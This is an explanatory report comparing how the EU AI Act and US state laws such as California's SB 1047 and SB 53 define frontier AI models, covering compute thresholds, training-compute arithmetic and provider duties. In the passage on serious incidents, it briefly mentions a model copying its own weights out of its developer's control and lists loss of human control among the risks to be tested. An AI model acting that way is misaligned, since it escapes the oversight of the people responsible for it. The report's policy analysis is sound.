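# Defining Frontier AI Models in Law: The EU AI Act and the US Approach Compared

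## How a law decides which AI models it covers

Governments have begun to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models separately from other AI. The European Union does so in the AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force on 1 August 2024. California and New York enacted narrower laws in 2025. The US Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive AI law, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2 December 2026).

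Legislators must first define which models or companies a frontier AI law covers. A list of named models soon goes out of date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, counted Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 among the most capable models of March 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic had a far stronger model, Mythos, in restricted release. Most legislators have therefore set a threshold for the amount of computation that a developer uses in training. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, and the threshold in the US state laws is ten times higher, at 10^26.

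### Models, systems and the companies behind them

A foundation model is a large model that one company trains at great expense and many people then use for different purposes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) divides development into two stages. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts it until it predicts the next word well. In post-training, the developer tunes the model to follow instructions and strengthens particular skills such as coding. The resulting model can draft a contract, fix a program or translate a letter, so nobody has to build a separate model for each job.

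The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for roughly what the US debate calls a foundation model. Under Article 3, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, such a model shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. In the US debate, frontier models are the most advanced foundation models, and the state statutes identify them by a numerical threshold for training.

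An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Someone has to add at least an interface before it becomes a product people can use, and the combination is called an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, are also systems. According to European Commission guidance, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface.

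The law also distinguishes between the companies along this chain. Suppose Meta trains a model, a software firm builds a legal research tool on it, and a law firm buys the tool. Meta is the developer, which the AI Act calls the provider of the model, because it develops the model and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or for free. The software firm is a downstream provider because it integrates a model into a system. The law firm is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. Frontier laws mostly concern the developer.

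One reason to single out that company is that its mistakes can affect more than its own products. If an image model readily produces child abuse imagery, every application that runs on it may do the same. Bommasani and colleagues add that a method for bypassing one language model's safeguards often works on others. Another reason is the fear that the strongest models pose dangers that weaker ones do not. The California report cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and OpenAI's own statement that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Experts disagree widely about this evidence, with some expecting society-wide harm within months and others decades from now.

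Events in 2026 made the concern more concrete for a US administration that had been hostile to AI regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts how the AI model Mythos reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems. The White House then briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release, but the order it issued in June made participation voluntary.

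Another argument is that legal duties should be proportionate to a developer's resources. Heavy duties can ruin a small firm, but a developer with the money for a very large training run can also pay for a compliance department. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions, and says that only a handful of companies make models in the Act's upper tier. US banking law is based on similar reasoning, with closer supervision for banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Not everyone accepts that AI needs a special category of this kind.

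### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers in the format computers use for decimals and very large values. This total is easy to confuse with speed because engineers rate chips in operations per second, and CSIS defines FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second". President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used both measures. It set a threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. Its separate threshold for large computing clusters, described by Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, was 10^20 operations per second.

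For many language models, anyone who knows two facts can estimate the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. During training, each token passes forward through the network to produce a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass then calculates how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

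Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's paper, has 405 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. That is almost four times the EU threshold and about 38% of the US one. By the same formula, the model crossed the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through pre-training, and would have needed about 41 trillion to cross the US threshold. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), about 1/120 of the compute used for Llama.

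The estimate depends on both the size of a model and the amount of training data, and a large difference in one can outweigh the other. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give estimates for several small, unnamed models. One has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters, about six times as many, but took less compute, 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because it was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

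The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters at a time, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the usual practice of counting only those. A company can also calculate compute from its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's example is a model that took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, Llama's total would take about 21 million hours of chip time.

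Which compute counts toward the 10^25 threshold is partly a legal question. In its guidelines, the Commission says providers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. If a company generates 100 artificial training examples, keeps ten and does not publish the data, it counts the compute for all 100. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger parent model whose outputs it used to train a smaller one. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

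They also tolerate an error of 30% in either direction. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, just below the threshold, might have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. Llama's figure is nearly four times the threshold, so an error of that size would not bring it below.

Compute appeals to legislators largely because developers can estimate it before training starts, and they usually do so for their own budgets. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. Training also leaves physical evidence in the chips and electricity it uses. But Ansari finds that governments rely on the figures that companies report and have no independent technical means of checking them. Whether compute identifies the right models is also disputed, and the Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy".

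### Five choices in a scope clause

A statute's scope clause defines which models, companies or acts the statute covers. To write one, lawmakers must decide what to regulate, what to measure, where to set the threshold, which event triggers the duties, and who may change the threshold later.

A law can regulate a model, a company or a use. Much of the AI Act regulates uses, such as screening job applicants with software, but its chapter on general-purpose models covers the models however they are used. A law can also combine these approaches. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state Senate in 2026, would have covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties only on those earning at least $500 million a year (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Some scholars would base coverage on the company alone.

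Bommasani and colleagues distinguish measures based on the developer (such as its headcount), the cost of building the model, the model's test results, and its impact once people use it. Other fields of law have precedents for each. US workplace rules partly exempt businesses with ten employees or fewer from keeping injury records, and the EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with 45 million monthly users. They advise legislators to choose a measure that fits the law's purpose, such as revenue or headcount if they want to protect start-ups, or the model's capabilities if they are worried about misuse. Training compute measures cost, but legislators mostly use it as a proxy for capability or risk.

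The choice of threshold then largely determines which models a law covers, as Llama shows. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary because risk rises gradually, so two nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of it. Thresholds can also use measures other than FLOP. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, used a training cost of $100 million.

A law's duties can begin when a developer starts training a model, first uses it internally, or releases it. The AI Act's main trigger is "placing on the market", the first time a provider makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. However, a provider may have to notify the Commission of an upper-tier model while still training it. When duties begin limits which criteria a law can use to decide which models it covers. If a law relies on user numbers, for example, a developer learns that it is covered only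 after release, so the law can hardly require it to take care over training data.

Finally, a law can give someone the power to revise its threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, without the legislature having to pass a new law. Revision is urgent because the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to figures Ansari cites. At that rate, training compute would grow by the tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds in about 20 months.

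Every frontier law discussed below settles these five points, sometimes by omission. For example, if a statute gives nobody the power to change the number, only the legislature can change it.

### The instruments and their status in December 2026

The EU's AI Act is law, and its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces part of the amended text.

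The US list is longer and less settled. The nearest thing to a federal frontier statute is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a House bill dated 23 July 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had released a discussion draft in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan is now reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time a new Congress sits in January.

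The White House and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, have acted without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes. The table's entries for Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts reflect what CSIS found in June 2026, and the New York start date comes from an April 2026 report by Mondaq, a legal news service.

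| Instrument | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Applicable from 2 August 2025 | In force; Commission enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | July 2025 | In use; voluntary |
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14365, on state AI laws | 11 December 2025 | In force |
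| White House legislative framework | 20 March 2026 | Recommendations to Congress; no legal force |
| US executive order on pre-release access to models | June 2026 | Issued; voluntary for companies |
| FTC policy statement on state AI laws | 1 July 2026 | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Proposed; under revision |
| California SB 1047 | September 2024 | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force |
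| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | By June 2026 | Approved |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Pending in June 2026 | Proposed |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Pending in June 2026 | Proposed |
| Utah HB 286 | 2026 session | Failed in the state Senate |

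## The European approach: two tiers of general-purpose model

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by intended purpose and proposed strict rules for the riskier purposes. General-purpose models fit badly into that scheme because their developers cannot know what customers will build, and a flaw in one model can reach every product built on it.

The European Commission argues that providers of general-purpose models have a particular responsibility toward the downstream providers that build products on them. Downstream providers need to understand a model's capabilities to build a lawful product, and they depend on the model's developer for that information. Legislators were also concerned about the most advanced models. They wrote in Recital 97 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede its articles, that models with systemic risk should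 always carry the relevant duties because of their potentially significant negative effects.

Legislators came to this position late. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the draft was already 19 months old, and the chatbot's popularity surprised them (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the providers of all foundation models. France, Germany and Italy resisted, arguing in November that companies should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Negotiators settled on two tiers in December. All providers of general-purpose models would have binding duties, mostly about documentation and copyright, but only providers of the most capable models would have safety duties. A code of practice, drafted with the companies' help, would supply the detail.

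### Which models are general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model by its generality and sets no numerical threshold. It mentions self-supervised training on a large amount of data as a typical feature. Such training, for example next-word prediction, doesn't require people to label each piece of data by hand. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

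A company cannot easily tell whether its model has "significant generality", and the European Commission thought it impossible to list every task that such a model should be able to perform. The indicative criterion in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines is that the model's training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and that the model can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission gives language the most weight because a model that generates it can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

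The 10^23 FLOP threshold is based on Recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size, and seven came to about 10^23 FLOP or more. It had consulted the public on a different figure, but then dropped several smaller reference models because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. GPT-3 used 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, about three times the lower threshold. The upper-tier threshold is a hundred times the lower one.

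A model can meet both parts of the criterion and still fall outside the law if it does only one narrow job. The Commission's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech, which generates text but is not general-purpose. The same goes for a model that only composes songs or sharpens images. A chess or weather model fails the second part of the criterion, however much compute its developer used. Conversely, a model below 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Most companies can rely on the compute threshold instead of arguing about whether a model is general-purpose, but they can still make that argument if the threshold gives an odd result.

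### How a model enters the upper tier

Under Article 51 as enacted, a model belongs to the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The test is relative, and the European Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve. A model could therefore meet the test in 2025 and fail it two years later without having changed. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a blog of the law firm DLA Piper, this leaves the Commission broad leeway.

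Companies could hardly plan around such a test alone, so legislators added a compute threshold. A model trained using more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission may amend the threshold by delegated act.

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate total compute before the main pre-training run begins. A company planning to train a model of Llama's size on the same amount of data would estimate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the two weeks would start once it had that estimate. In its notification, the company states the estimate to two significant figures and explains its method.

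If the estimate falls below the threshold, the company has to keep counting the compute it uses. If it plans for 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses another 6 × 10^23 for fine-tuning, the total comes to about 1.01 × 10^25, and it must notify the Commission.

#### Rebutting the presumption

Along with its notification, a provider may argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks. The most direct argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished. The European Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider has a better chance with a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than with one at 5 × 10^25.

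Before rejecting these arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. The upper-tier duties still apply while the provider contests the classification. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. If the facts behind that decision change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can then reverse the decision.

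In the US state laws, a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, even if its developer can show that it performs poorly. In the EU, the compute threshold determines who has to produce the evidence. The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must show that it lags behind the leading models, while the Commission must show that a model below the threshold belongs among them. Companies can still check the figure before training, and they can contest their classification if the figure is a poor guide to their model's capabilities. However, a provider that does so faces uncertainty until the Commission decides.

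#### Designation by the Commission

A model below the compute threshold can also have high-impact capabilities, and on the Commission's reading it belongs to the upper tier as soon as it has them. But its provider may not have to notify the Commission, because only reaching the threshold or making a large modification to an upper-tier model triggers notification, unless the Commission adds other benchmarks by delegated act. In practice, the Commission would have to identify and designate such a model itself.

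Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria for designation. Some concern how the developer made the model, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and the training compute, which the Commission may infer from the cost, duration or energy use of training. Others concern what the model can do, including its benchmark results, its ability to learn new tasks, its autonomy and its access to tools. The criteria also cover the types of input the model takes, such as biological sequences.

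The remaining criteria concern the model's reach. The European Union presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end users also counts.

Reaching 10,000 business users does not automatically put a model in the upper tier, because Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of the criteria. However, the European Commission advises in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A model could therefore fall in the upper tier because of what it does as an agent, even if training it took less than 10^25 FLOP.

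The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, as the European Commission summarises it, the panel may send such an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions of Article 51. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only for new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If a provider should have notified the Commission but did not, its duties date back to the moment its model met the condition.

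### What each tier requires

*General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, sets out the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The table combines its account with the Commission's guidelines.

| Duty of the provider | General-purpose model | General-purpose model with a qualifying open-source licence | Model with systemic risk |
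|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to downstream providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy to comply with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission of the model | No | No | Yes |
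| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

The documentation covers matters such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, intended tasks and release date. The AI Office may ask about the model's design, training and estimated energy use, as Smith and colleagues point out, but downstream providers have no right to that information. They receive what they need to integrate the model and meet their own obligations.

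Providers of upper-tier models must also look for dangers through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, for example by getting it to help with a cyberattack. The European Commission interprets "serious incident" to include major security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company's control. The term also covers deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, whether the model causes them directly or indirectly.

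These duties are ongoing. The Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same main pre-training run as one model, from the start of that run. A provider that assesses a chatbot model's risks in January and trains the model to operate computers in June therefore cannot rely on the January assessment indefinitely. It has to reassess the risks at regular intervals and before important decisions. The provider of a model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

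The rules also apply to developers outside the EU. Suppose a US company supplies a model to a Canadian firm, which builds it into an app and sells the app in the EU. The US company is the model's provider unless it has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU. If it has, the Canadian firm becomes the provider and takes over the duties.

### The open-source exemption

Legislators exempted open-source developers from some duties partly because open models support research and innovation. They also reasoned that publishing a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use already serves much of the documentation's purpose. Open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because a model's weights reveal little about that data.

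Many models that people call open do not qualify, because the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and licences that require further permission once a product passes a certain number of users. A developer may add proportionate safety terms that restrict use in areas where the model would pose a significant risk to the public.

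The developer may not charge for the model either. The Commission counts indirect payment as charging, which includes offering the model only on a website with advertising or requiring users' personal data for anything beyond security. The developer may sell optional support if people can use the model freely without it.

The exemption does not apply in the upper tier. The provider of a model like Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have the full set of duties under any licence unless it rebutted the presumption. This follows from the purpose of the upper tier, since publishing a model's weights does not test whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

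### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission treats the original provider's own modifications as part of the same model's lifecycle.

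Suppose a software firm fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on one billion tokens of court judgments. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. The firm remains a downstream user of Meta's model, because to become a provider it would have to use more than a third of Llama's training compute, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than 5,000 times as much. It would need to train the model on more than 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of the 15.6 trillion that Meta used.

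The number of parameters is the same before and after, so it cancels out of this comparison. The rule therefore treats large and small models alike, whereas a single absolute figure would have been much easier to reach with a large model. For the Commission's example of a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, the threshold is 12 trillion tokens, or about 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

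If the modifier does not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. If Meta had kept Llama's training figures secret, the software firm would have come under the law after about 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 5.2 trillion.

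In the lower tier, a modifier that becomes a provider only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model is in the upper tier, the modified model presumably is too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot foresee the effects of such an extensive modification.

The Commission expects few companies to meet the criterion at present. Compute is a rough guide to how much a modification changes a model's risk. A company might remove a model's safeguards with a short training run, using far less than a third of the original compute. The underlying test would still let the Commission treat that company as a provider, since the change in risk could be significant, but the company could not tell this from the compute threshold.

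### The Code of Practice and the 2026 amendments

Under Article 55, the main duty of a provider of an upper-tier model is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The article does not specify which risks to look for, which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice of July 2025 specifies some of these details.

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is for providers in the upper tier. A company that signs the safety chapter commits to writing a framework for managing systemic risk throughout a model's life. It must examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation of people. The company decides in advance how much risk it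 will accept and tests the model against that limit. It then reports its results and safeguards to the AI Office, normally by the time it places the model on the market.

Much therefore still depends on the company's judgment, since it proposes its own level of acceptable risk. The Code mainly requires it to write that level down and justify it to the AI Office.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission gives companies reasons to sign. It mainly checks whether signatories keep their commitments. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and can expect more requests for information. A company may also sign only some chapters, but it loses the advantage for those it leaves out.

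Following the Code gives a company weaker protection than following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties that the standard covers. The Commission regards the Code as a temporary tool until standards for general-purpose models exist.

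The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, confirmed the Code's modest legal status. It removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law. According to the recitals, formal approval is unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. The Commission still assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and must publish its assessment.

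The Omnibus made no other changes to the two tiers. Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XIII are unchanged, including the 10^25 threshold and the Commission's power to amend it. Legislators postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because technical standards were late, but did not postpone the rules for providers of general-purpose models.

Two changes affect these providers indirectly. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. If one subsidiary trains a model and another turns it into a chatbot, the Office generally supervises both. The Omnibus also allows model providers to process sensitive personal data, such as information about health or ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They must meet strict safeguards, and they are not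 required to look for such biases.

### Capability and systemic risk

Under the first route in Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) requires more. The risk must be specific to those capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The impact may come from the model's reach or from its actual or foreseeable effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. A very capable model with a dozen customers would count as a "model with systemic risk" even if no one had yet shown that it could have such an impact.

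In reply, the European Commission can point to the rebuttal procedure. The Commission accepts that a highly capable model may, in exceptional cases, present no systemic risk, and Article 52 lets the provider argue this. But it does not accept safeguards as grounds for the argument. A model with good safeguards still poses risks that somebody has to keep assessing and mitigating, and a company that left the upper tier because of its safeguards would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain them.

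This is reasonable for a law meant to work before harm occurs, because a model's reach becomes known only after release and its capabilities are the best available sign of what it might do. But in practice, "systemic risk" comes close to meaning "as capable as the leading models", so the provider of a powerful, narrowly distributed model can argue little except that the model is less capable than it appears.

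Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that the AI Act's concept of systemic risk is too narrow. In finance, systemic risk means that failures spread between connected institutions until they endanger the whole system, and regulators study those connections as well as the individual banks. The AI Act ties the risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Yet a mediocre model can do widespread damage if many employers and lenders rely on it and it discriminates against the same people each time. Several models trained on similar data may also fail in the same way at the same time, even if none is especially capable.

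Designation is a partial remedy because the criteria in Annex XIII include reach. The European Commission also describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. Hacker and colleagues reply that the annex is still tied to a definition based on the most advanced models. The Act's wording supports their objection. If the Commission designated a weaker model for its reach, the provider would have to mitigate "systemic risks", which Article 3(65) limits to risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

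Designation also does not deal well with failures that several companies' models share, because Article 55 places its duties on each provider separately. The Act addresses discrimination in hiring mainly through its rules for high-risk uses, which the Omnibus has postponed until December 2027.

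## The US state approach: the largest models from the largest developers

US state legislators began with a narrower concern than the European Union's. They wanted to prevent catastrophes, such as a terrorist using a model to build a biological weapon, and addressed issues like deepfakes and online privacy in separate bills. They also wanted to avoid burdening start-ups. This made definition difficult, because they had to identify the few models that might be dangerous before anyone had shown that they were.

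Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California and New York kept a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which CSIS traces to President Biden's Executive Order 14110, but changed the second test they combined with it. At first they used the cost of training a model, and later the revenue of the company that trained it.

### SB 1047 and the cost of training

California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047) in August 2024. The bill applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and that computation cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described such models as so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist".

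Training a model with 10^26 operations would cost $100 million, the bill's cost threshold, if chip time cost about $1.78 an hour. This assumes that Nvidia H100 chips run at half their peak speed, as in the European Commission's example, and so need about 56 million hours of chip time. If computing became cheaper, a developer could use more than 10^26 operations, spend less than $100 million and fall outside the bill. A state agency could have reset the compute threshold from 2027, but the statute would have kept the cost threshold at $100 million, adjusted only for inflation.

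A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning someone else's, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. This compute threshold was 30% of the main one, close to the one third that the European Commission later chose for modifiers. Unlike SB 1047's threshold, the Commission's depends on the compute used for the original model.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from 2026 it would have needed an independent audit every year. Companies that ran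 large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model. Fines for a first offence could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, or about $10 million for the cheapest covered model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether a company used the model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted a law that could keep up with the technology and was based on an empirical analysis of where it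 was heading.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that the state has to choose between requiring developers to build powerful systems safely and restricting what people do with them afterwards. He thought the second option hopeless because nobody could enforce the restrictions. This is a fair answer to the point about high-risk settings, at least for a model that can help make a weapon, since someone making a weapon will not obey a rule about permitted uses. It does not answer the point about small models, which legislators could have covered only with a test of what a model can do. Nobody can run such a test before training, when most of SB 1047's duties began.

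### The working group's criteria

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a group of experts. In the group's final report of June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues did not endorse or oppose any bill. They recommended judging each possible measure, such as compute, revenue or test results, by three practical criteria:

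- **Determination time**, meaning how early a developer can know the result.
- **Measurability**, meaning how hard the quantity is to measure and whether experts agree on a method.
- **External verifiability**, meaning whether anyone outside the company can check the result. The group pointed to an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning. If companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may simply conclude that it does not.

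Every measure has weaknesses. Compute is known early and there are accepted methods for counting it, but it does little to predict how people will use a model. Impact is much closer to the harm that legislators care about, but it is known too late to govern training, and the developer of an open model may never learn who uses it. Test results fall between the two, and experts have not agreed which tests to trust.

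The group therefore advised against using compute alone. If legislators used it at all, it would work best as an easy first filter to find models that might deserve closer scrutiny. The group was also wary of generic tests of company size. Such tests could miss a company like DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer that had built a highly influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic are small by number of employees. The tests could also catch a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

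Its last piece of advice was to let someone replace the measure itself, as well as the number, as the technology changes.

### SB 53: model size and company revenue

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Legislators kept compute as the first filter and made revenue, a measure of company size, the second, rather than a test of capability or impact.

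The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. SB 1047 did not have these requirements, so it could have covered a very large weather model that SB 53 leaves out.

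The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. A model that takes 9 × 10^25 operations to pre-train becomes a frontier model if its developer then uses 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Meta could use another 6 × 10^25 operations to improve Llama 3.1 405B without making it a frontier model.

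A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it. A software firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model therefore seems to stay outside the law unless it passes that threshold itself. In the EU, the firm could become a provider by fine-tuning with a third of the compute used to train the original model.

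A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, "together with its affiliates", had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a large corporation cannot avoid the definition by training its models in a small subsidiary. Revenue counts whether or not it comes from AI.

#### Catastrophic risk

The purpose of the duties is to manage catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

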